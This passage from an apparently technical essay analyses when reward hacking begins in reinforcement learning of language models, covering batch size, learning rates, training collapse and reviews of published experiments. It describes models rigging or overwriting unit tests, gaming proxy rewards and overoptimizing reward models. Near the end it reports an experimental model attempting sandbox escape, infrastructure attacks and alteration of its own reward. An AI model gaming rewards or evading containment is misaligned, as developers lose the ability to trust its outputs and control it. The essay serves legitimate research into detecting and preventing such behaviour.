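In a batch of $B$ rollouts, the error in the gradient has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2/B$, which is $B_{\text{noise}}/B$ times that of the true gradient. If the noise scale is 10,000 and the batch size is 256, the error is about six times as long as the true gradient. Doubling the batch size makes each update nearly twice as useful when the batch is much smaller than the noise scale and the trainer also adjusts the learning rate, but it has almost no benefit when the batch is much larger than the noise scale.

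McCandlish and colleagues derive a trade-off for runs that use the best learning rate at each batch size. The invented example below assumes a noise scale of 1,000 and a task that takes at least 100 updates, however large the batch.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1,100,000 |

With small batches, the number of samples needed to reach a given level of performance hardly changes with batch size, while with large batches the number of updates hardly changes. The gradient noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude in image recognition, language modelling, Atari games and the game Dota 2. The noise scale also grew during training.

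A rare exploit has its own noise scale. If the exploit makes up a fraction $q$ of answers, its share of a batch has a relative variance of $(1-q)/(qB)$, which gives a noise scale of $(1-q)/q$. This is 999 rollouts when the exploit appears in 0.1% of answers and nine when it appears in 10%. If nothing else made the gradient noisy, the exploit's early growth would depend on the number of samples and its later spread would depend on the number of updates. In a real model, everything else in the answers also adds noise to the gradients of the same weights, so the overall noise scale is probably much larger.

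### What Adam does with a larger batch

Now let $g$ and $\sigma$ refer to a single weight. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so the directed movement per update, meaning the part that does not cancel over time, is about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2+\sigma^2/B}}.$$

When noise dominates, the directed movement is close to $\eta g\sqrt{B}/\sigma$, so quadrupling the batch size doubles it. When noise is negligible, the directed movement is $\eta$, regardless of batch size.

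Suppose hacking begins after a certain amount of directed movement, and a run with 256 rollouts per update reaches that amount after 100 updates, or 25,600 samples. The table shows when hacking should begin with 1,024 rollouts per update. The last column compares the cumulative learning rate at onset with that of the 256-rollout run.

| Gradient | Learning rate | Updates to onset | Samples to onset | Cumulative learning rate |
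|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | Same | 50 | 51,200 | 50% |
| Mostly noise | Doubled | 25 | 25,600 | 50% |
| Little noise | Same | 100 | 102,400 | 100% |
| Little noise | Doubled | 50 | 51,200 | 100% |

If the gradient is noisy and the learning rate is unchanged, increasing the batch size makes onset take fewer updates but more samples. The number of samples stays constant only if the learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size, and the number of updates stays constant only if the gradient has little noise and the learning rate is unchanged. An onset at 50 updates and 51,200 samples could occur with or without much gradient noise, so a researcher would need to know the learning rate to interpret it. When noise dominates, the cumulative learning rate at onset also depends on batch size, so it can predict onset only among runs with the same batch size.

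*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu et al., 2022) derives the square-root rule by approximating Adam with a stochastic differential equation, which describes steady movement plus random noise, and confirms the rule in vision and language experiments. Plain gradient descent follows a linear rule instead, because two updates with $n$ samples each have nearly the same effect as one update with $2n$ samples at twice the learning rate, provided the gradient changes little between the two updates.

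### Testing the square-root rule on language models

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per prompt and one update per collected batch. The table shows when each run reached about 77% accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

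| Rollouts per update | Learning rate (10⁻⁶) | Updates | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.7 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 60 | 122,880 |
| 4,096 | 2.0 | 30 | 122,880 |
| 8,192 | 2.8 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 32,768 | 5.7 | 6 | 196,608 |
| 2,048 (rate not scaled) | 1.0 | 100 | 204,800 |

When the batch grew from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts, the number of samples before hacking began did not change, as the theory predicts for a noisy gradient. The sample counts match exactly partly because of how the evaluations were spaced. When the researchers doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without raising the learning rate, hacking began after 100 updates instead of 120, which took 67% more samples. For a gradient that is mostly noise, we would expect about 85 updates and 41% more samples, so the larger batch reduced the number of updates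 by less than predicted.

The rule failed at 16,384 rollouts, possibly because noise made up less of the gradient at that batch size. Up to 8,192 rollouts, the gradient's length fell almost in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, as it would for pure noise. Doubling the batch to 16,384 multiplied the length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would give 0.71. A rough calculation from this puts the noise scale near 30,000 rollouts. In a PPO experiment with one rollout per prompt, learning curves similarly agreed for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts but not at 4,096.

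Runs with 128 prompts and groups of eight learned about as fast as runs with 64 prompts and groups of 16, so learning speed seemed to depend on the total number of rollouts. That may not hold for a rare exploit. The trainer favoured prompts that the model solved about half the time, so most groups of either size contained both right and wrong answers. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts, a group of 16 is about twice as likely as a group of eight to contain an example of it.

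### Several updates from the same rollouts

Suppose hacking begins at step 90 of a LeetCode run with one update per step, after 23,040 samples. If the trainer instead split each step's rollouts into four updates, with a noisy gradient and the same learning rate, each update would use a quarter as many samples and produce half as much directed movement. Onset would then take 180 updates, which is 45 steps or 11,520 samples.

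Using all 256 rollouts four times is closer to raising the learning rate fourfold. It repeats the noise along with the signal, and onset would come after about 90 updates but only 5,760 samples. Reusing rollouts can't speed up discovery of the exploit, however, because a batch that doesn't contain it still has nothing to reinforce on the fourth pass.

Clipping complicates both cases, because standard PPO sets its limit relative to the version of the model that produced the current rollouts. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) point out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that collecting fewer rollouts at a time updates this reference version more often, which lets the model change faster per sample. They replaced it with a moving average of recent weights, whose age, measured in samples, they could hold constant. With one pass over each batch and the square-root rule, agents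 trained on video games reached similar final scores whether they collected data from 256 copies of a game or from one.

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, making either 16 or eight updates from every 512 prompts. The run with 16 smaller updates learned faster at first, but its accuracy declined late in training. The run with eight was more stable and ended with higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping, because the number of updates affects how many samples are clipped. They tracked accuracy and did not look for exploits, so the decline is not evidence of reward hacking.

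In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues treat each cycle of collecting data and updating as one large step. Their simulated robots stopped improving when this step was too large for the amount of data collected. Learning resumed when they held the policy closer to its recent versions, and collecting more data per cycle also helped. They describe the estimated objective as a poor proxy for the true one, but they mean sampling error, which more data reduces. An error in the reward itself would remain, and more data may only help the model find it.

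### Two clocks

*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies the more common case of several updates per collection. It distinguishes the number of samples a model needs to make progress from the number it can use before training fails. These numbers differ when the learning rate follows the square-root rule.

Their theory assumes that noise dominates every update, and that the objective is roughly quadratic over one update. Under the square-root rule, a larger batch produces the same directed movement per sample in fewer, longer steps. On a curved surface, longer steps lose more of their benefit. The samples needed to reach a given level of performance are then approximately

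$$N = N_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_r}{B^*}\right),$$

where $B_r$ is the number of rollouts collected per step and $B^*$ is a critical size that shrinks as the learning rate rises.

For failure, they add the hypothesis that training breaks down once directed movement reaches a threshold, as long as the average gradient keeps roughly the same direction. If $b$ is the number of rollouts per update and $C$ is a constant for the model and task, failure should come after

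$$N_{\text{fail}} = C\,\frac{\sqrt{b}}{\eta}$$

samples. The square-root rule keeps $\sqrt{b}/\eta$ constant, so failure should come at the same sample count for every batch size.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Each step collected 512, 1,536, 4,096 or 8,192 rollouts and, in the main runs, made eight updates. Most runs lasted 98,304 samples. A run was counted as failed when its accuracy fell below half of its previous best. If accuracy never fell that far, the run was counted as failed at the first step where its gradient norm exceeded four times its early median and did so again in at least three of the next eight steps.

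Larger batches did need more samples to make the same progress. At the three learning rates tested, reaching 15% accuracy took 1.4, 1.7 and 2.3 times as many samples with 4,096 rollouts per step as with 512. The critical batch size fell from about 9,300 rollouts to 1,900 as the learning rate rose, although the noise scale stayed above 60,000 after the first few updates. With one update per step, the gap in samples needed was still 23 to 43%. In the results of Li, Wang and colleagues, the smallest batch also needed 17% fewer samples than the next smallest, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

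Unlike onset, failure followed the number of samples more closely than the number of updates. In one comparison without clipping, the run with 512 rollouts per step failed after 648 updates, or about 41,000 samples. The two runs with 4,096 rollouts per step failed after 56 and 80 updates, or about 29,000 and 41,000 samples. The fitted constant, 0.044, predicts failure at about 35,000 samples for all three.

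The full test covered 21 unclipped runs. Eighteen failed, 14 of them within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction. Li, Quan and colleagues also compared their formula with two alternatives, and both fitted significantly worse. In one, failure comes from accumulated noise, so the number of samples before failure is proportional to $b/\eta^2$. In the other, failure depends only on the learning rate, so the number is proportional to $1/\eta$. Failure depended somewhat less on the learning rate than their formula predicts, with fitted exponents of 0.64 and 0.72 instead of 1. Individual runs also varied widely. With 4,096 rollouts per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one seed failed after about 29,000 samples and another had not failed after 147,000.

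With clipping, which most trainers use, failure no longer came at the same sample count for both batch sizes. Clipping roughly doubled the time to failure for the 512-rollout runs, but the 4,096-rollout runs at the scaled learning rates did not fail before training stopped. At twice the scaled rate, a large-batch run failed, but took about four times as long to do so as without clipping. Longer steps push more samples past the clipping limit, so clipping restrains large batches more.

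### Collapse is not hacking

The failures in *Two Clocks* are training collapses. The researchers used a rule that checked the final answer as the reward, and did not compare it with a separate gold reward or look for exploits. At the highest learning rates, the KL divergence between the updated model and the model that produced the rollouts jumped by about four orders of magnitude. In some runs, every answer then reached the length limit and the gradient became exactly zero. Under GRPO, a zero gradient means that all answers in a group scored the same, which is different from an exploit that keeps raising the reward.

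In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) define collapse as a sudden, severe drop in the training reward, whereas in overoptimization the proxy reward keeps rising. They varied the learning rate and how often the model that produces the rollouts received the latest weights. When Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters collapsed, they did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, which is a cumulative learning rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every case. At slightly lower rates, the larger model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as it would have lasted if it had collapsed at the same cumulative learning rate. A lower learning rate can therefore prevent this kind of collapse as well as delay it, but the collapse is caused by outdated rollouts rather than a flaw in the reward.

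The Adam calculation could still apply to hacking, because it concerns how fast a model moves along its path, whatever lies on that path. But the model also has to learn an exploit, so the progress formula may be a better guide than the failure formula. Suppose hacking begins after 20,000 samples in a run that collects 512 rollouts and makes eight updates per step. If the trainer instead collects 4,096 rollouts per step and scales the learning rate, the failure formula again predicts onset at 20,000 samples. If the exploit spreads as accuracy did at the middle learning rate, onset would come at about 34,000. If the number of updates determined onset, it would come at 160,000. An experiment that counted exploits could easily rule out 160,000, but would need repeated runs to distinguish 20,000 from 34,000.

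### Repeated prompts

The number of samples doesn't show how many different prompts they came from. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model against an AI judge on a random 20% of the original problems, with all other settings unchanged. Training reward and hacking both rose faster. Each update used as many samples as before, so the rise was faster whether measured in updates or samples, and neither count can explain the difference. At any given sample count, the model had seen each prompt five times as often.

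Repetition of problems also affects comparisons of batch size. In the LeetCode runs, 90 steps with 16 prompts each amount to about 1.5 passes through the problems, while 90 steps with 64 prompts each amount to about 5.8. If hacking began at an earlier step with 64 prompts, the cause could be the larger batch or the extra repetition. Drawing 64 rollouts for each of 16 prompts would avoid the extra repetition, but it would change the group size. A larger set of problems would let the researcher hold both repetition and group size constant.

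## Does longer training always end in hacking?

Several groups have trained models for a long time with little hacking, or have seen the hack rate level off well below 100%. Under the growth rules, however, hacking eventually begins as long as the exploit earns more than every other answer. Asking whether onset depends on the number of updates or samples also assumes that hacking eventually begins.

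Longer training may not lead to hacking if the learning rate decays too soon, the KL penalty is strong or the model never samples the exploit. Hacking can also stall when an exploit earns only as much as an honest solution, because GRPO provides little training signal once nearly every answer passes. At a pass rate of 99%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no failure, and those groups don't change the mix of exploits and honest solutions. A flat hack rate can therefore be permanent, but it can also be one that would have risen with more training.

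### Twice as many steps

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this by doubling the length of their runs. They trained Qwen3-4B by GRPO on LeetCode problems with the rigged-test loophole, using 256 rollouts per step. On an easier set of problems, about half of which the model could solve before training, six of ten runs were hacking by step 400. By step 800, the hack rate and true performance on test problems had barely changed for any seed, and Wong and colleagues conclude that training had converged.

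This is the most direct evidence that longer training does not always lead to hacking, but it comes from only the four runs that had not started hacking by step 400. If each had a 50% chance of starting in the next 400 steps, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them did. A smaller risk per run could easily go undetected. The extra steps also reused the same problem set, which the model had already been through about 6.5 times.

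The learning rate after step 400 also matters. The training recipe used a cosine schedule. If a cosine schedule falls to zero, the last quarter of the run contributes only 2.5% of the cumulative learning rate, so training slows down whether or not the model has finished changing.

The hack rate can appear to level off only because the learning rate has decayed. Suppose the three-answer model trains for 180 steps while the learning rate falls from 0.05 to zero along a cosine curve. Exploits make up 25% of answers at step 90, 42% at step 135 and 45% at step 180. At a constant learning rate of 0.05, they would have passed 50% at step 94. Another 180 steps at a learning rate near zero would leave them at 45%, but raising the learning rate back to 0.05 would take them past 50% in about four steps. The 800-step result is therefore good evidence of a real plateau only if the learning rate after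 step 400 was high enough to change the model.

### Twenty-six exploits instead of one

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers had difficulty getting hacking to start. They built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. They also ran a secure checker as the gold measure and tracked the gap between the two rewards. In reinforcement learning with Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of the gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checkers missed, so deliberate hacking grew even more slowly.

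EleutherAI tried different hyperparameters, single and repeated attempts at each problem, and different mixtures of exploits. No run within its budget reached a high hack rate unless the model was prompted to look for hacks. Hacking was still increasing slowly when these runs ended, so they are best treated as censored, meaning they don't show whether longer training would have led to a high hack rate.

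The exploits were probably too rare for the model to learn, rather than too weakly rewarded, since they earned reward on problems it couldn't solve. Asking for hacks makes the model sample them more often, and that was the only change that led to hacking. Having 26 exploits may also have slowed learning, because reinforcing one does little to make the others more likely unless the model generalizes.

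A fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. A smaller Qwen3 model did learn to hack within 100 steps in the LeetCode runs, where the same rigged test worked on every problem. The slow start therefore seems to depend on the combination of model and exploits, and does not show that Qwen models resist hacking in general.

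### Seven failed attempts in Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven failed attempts to produce hacking with GRPO. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had already learned from examples to play Wordle, a game of guessing a secret word in up to six turns. The proxy reward gave points for coloured tiles, which mark letters that occur in the word. The gold reward gave points for solving the game, and more for solving it quickly. The model could hack by collecting coloured tiles instead of solving the game.

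In the first four attempts, the proxy was an average over turns, and the exploit raised it too little. The exploit's advantage, calculated using the secret words, was only 0.03 to 0.04. Two of these runs produced better players, which solved 66.5% and 68% of games, up from 57.5% before training.

The last three attempts added up the tile rewards instead of averaging them, so longer games earned more reward. The final two also gave more reward for letters in the wrong place, and in those a player that collected tiles could earn about 1.2 more than one that solved the game quickly. The exploit was also not too rare for training to pick up, since longer games already tended to earn more in 200 games played before this training, with a correlation of 0.47.

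In the sixth attempt, the average game length reached 5.38 and then 6.00 turns between groups 60 and 80, then fell to 3.75 by group 100, the end of training. The post presents this as hacking that appeared and then disappeared. However, each group consisted of eight games with the same secret word, and the three averages match totals of 43, 48 and 30 turns over eight games. If each average describes a single group, the rise and fall may only reflect harder and easier words.

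The seventh attempt removed the KL penalty. The model still solved 60.5% of games, but the gold reward fell from 0.297 to 0.278, which suggests that the model was solving them more slowly. Slower games would raise the summed proxy used in training, but the test for hacking used the average proxy, which fell slightly. These changes could be the beginning of hacking or noise, since the evaluation covered only 200 games and one training seed.

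These last two attempts most likely showed no hacking because the runs were short. A hundred groups of eight games is 800 rollouts, about as many as in three steps of the LeetCode runs.

### When honest answers hold back the exploit

Stopping training early can also make hacking seem to have gone away. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on LeetCode problems, where the models could overwrite the test function. In the first ten steps, many answers overwrote it with real checks, which the model's own solution then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly wrote honest solutions. After that, they overwrote the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed, and hacking became dominant. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

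If a run ended at step 20, it would look as if the model had tried hacking and given it up. Wu and Tang think the honest phase helped the model learn what a passing answer looks like. The growth rules offer a simpler explanation. Overwritten tests that fail and overwritten tests that always pass are different answers, so the first can become rarer while the second, initially much less common, spreads. Counting all overwritten tests together would hide this, but counting only those that earned the reward would show whether successful hacking ever declined.

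They then made the problems easier. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and did return to it. To test whether honest reward caused this difference, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 made the final phase begin earlier in both models.

Phi-4-mini could therefore find the exploit and earn reward from it, but it seems to have kept solving the problems legitimately because correct answers were common enough to compete with hacks. This resembles the plateau that Wong and colleagues found on easier problems, and it means that the plateau may not last if the problems become harder. However, removing correct rollouts also leaves fewer rollouts for the update and makes hacks a larger share of them, so the experiment changes more than how much reward comes from correct answers.

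### Replacing the reward model

Developers can also prolong useful training by correcting the reward. With learned reward models, they can collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idealized prediction for this. Let $d$ be the square root of the total KL distance, and suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, that every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the gains add up. The total gold reward is then

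$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

The slope is zero at

$$d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1},$$

which is $k$ times the distance at the peak with a single reward model. The gold reward at the peak is also $k$ times as high. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, four rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 321, because KL distance is the square of $d$, and raise the gold reward there from 0.90 to 3.6. Hacking would be postponed for as long as the developer kept supplying new reward models.

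The prediction assumes that every round pushes the model in the same direction. If the rounds pushed it in unrelated directions, their KL distances would add instead, and the peak would move only to about 80 nats.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter model using PPO for 6,000 steps per round, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weak KL penalty. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled new comparisons for each round. They held these settings fixed and varied how they combined the data, the reward models and the starting points of successive rounds. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

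The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original model. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL distances. The improvements became small after about three rounds, although the formula predicts the same gain from each round. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

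These restarted runs don't test the formula's prediction about distance, because each restart erases the distance the policy has covered. Continuing from the previous round's policy is a closer test. In those runs, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training, which matters because a new reward model can't reinforce good answers that the policy no longer gives.

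Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. The formula assumes that each round ends after a chosen distance, while these rounds had a fixed number of steps and often went past the peak. Stopping each round near its peak would test the formula more fairly. The experiment suggests that a new reward model helps much less if it is introduced after the old one has already been overoptimized.

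### A new reward model without new labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrained the reward model every 100,000 training samples, using the original comparisons but giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to produce. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO for 300,000 samples beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a separate gold reward model. Training with the retrained reward models raised this to 71.4% after two rounds (200,000 samples) and 73.6% after three (300,000 samples).

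Their method also changed the KL penalty. After each round, the penalty measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original model. They tested the changes separately in further runs with one seed each.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value model and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference but the same reward model | 67.5% |
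| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Ordinary PPO evidently levelled off because the KL penalty kept the policy too close to its reference, while the old reward model was still useful. Weakening the penalty from the start also helped, but less than the full method.

It's less clear how much the reweighting contributed. To avoid extreme weights, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair of answers that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more than before. Some of the remaining benefit may come from fitting the reward model again, since a new fit could have different errors from the ones the policy had learned to exploit.

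Each round had a fixed length, so this experiment also does not test whether $k$ rounds multiply the distance at the peak by $k$. The third round added less than the average gain of the earlier rounds, but this may be because win rates have a ceiling and all the reward models learned from the same labels. Retraining every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining every 100,000, probably because PPO had to relearn its value model after each change.

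### Earlier studies of training time

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied training time as one of several aspects of an agent's capability. They trained agents in four environments, including simulated traffic control and an Atari game, and measured both the proxy and the true reward. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. Whether this happened depended on the flaw in the reward, and longer training did no damage when the flaw was harmless.

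Overoptimization in language models can begin before training has used all of its data once. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods, training models on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. True performance often began to fall within the first epoch, which is one pass through the data, so these early declines can't be explained by repeated examples.

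In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments, DPO and a weighted version of it also got worse with longer training, so they reported both after 100,000 samples, while PPO trained for 300,000. Offline training has no rollouts where the model could discover a rare exploit, so this decline resembles the gradual drift seen with learned reward models more than the spread of a test-rigging exploit.

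### What compute-scaling studies measure

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with computation. They fitted the pass rate $R$ after an amount of computation $C$ with an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the level it approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to get halfway there, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the curve fitted to its earlier part.

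The pass rate came mainly from mathematics problems kept out of the training data and marked by the same kind of automatic check as in training, so it shows whether the model gets better at the trained objective on new problems. It isn't an independent gold reward. In the invented run in the first section, the proxy reward also rises along an S-shaped curve while the gold reward collapses. Mathematics problems with known answers leave less room for hacking than coding tasks where the model's program can alter its own tests, so these smooth curves may well reflect real progress. However, they can't rule out hacking on tasks with weaker checks.

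In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) provide somewhat better evidence that long training can be safe. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, periodically replacing the KL reference with a recent version of the model, and scores on separate benchmarks kept improving. Separate benchmarks can reveal a trick that works only on the training problems, but not one that also works on the benchmarks.

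Neither these studies nor the 2026 studies of batch size and training collapse counted exploits, so we can't assume their long runs were free of hacking.

### Long production runs

Laboratories publish little about when hacking begins in their largest runs. The most detailed recent disclosure is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and went back to a version from three days earlier.

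Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes the signs of hacking. The model wrote comments to a reviewer in tasks that had none, and it added many caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty scored them highly. Anthropic changed the training environment before continuing. The three days are how much training Anthropic discarded, and hacking may have begun earlier or later in the run. Neither news report gives a learning rate, batch size or number of updates, so the episode can't be compared with the small experiments.

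In April, Anthropic stopped changing its production environments, each a set of tasks with a grader, for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10% had problems, which ITmedia lists as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Xataka adds that the company had been building environments faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

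A long production run differs from 800 steps on a fixed set of LeetCode problems if the developer keeps adding environments, because each one may bring a new exploit. If only 2% of new environments contain an exploit that the model can find, a run that adds 100 environments has an 87% chance of including at least one such exploit, even if hacking has plateaued in every older environment. Longer training would then lead to more hacking because the model encounters more loopholes, regardless of how many updates it takes to learn each one.

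Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments in which hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, this model tried to escape its sandbox, attack infrastructure and alter its own reward function. Anthropic's released models did not do this to a similar degree. The experiment concerns the effect of a large amount of hacking, not its timing, but it shows why a developer might discard several days of training rather than wait to see whether the hack rate levels off. In a later assessment of the security incidents, Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour.
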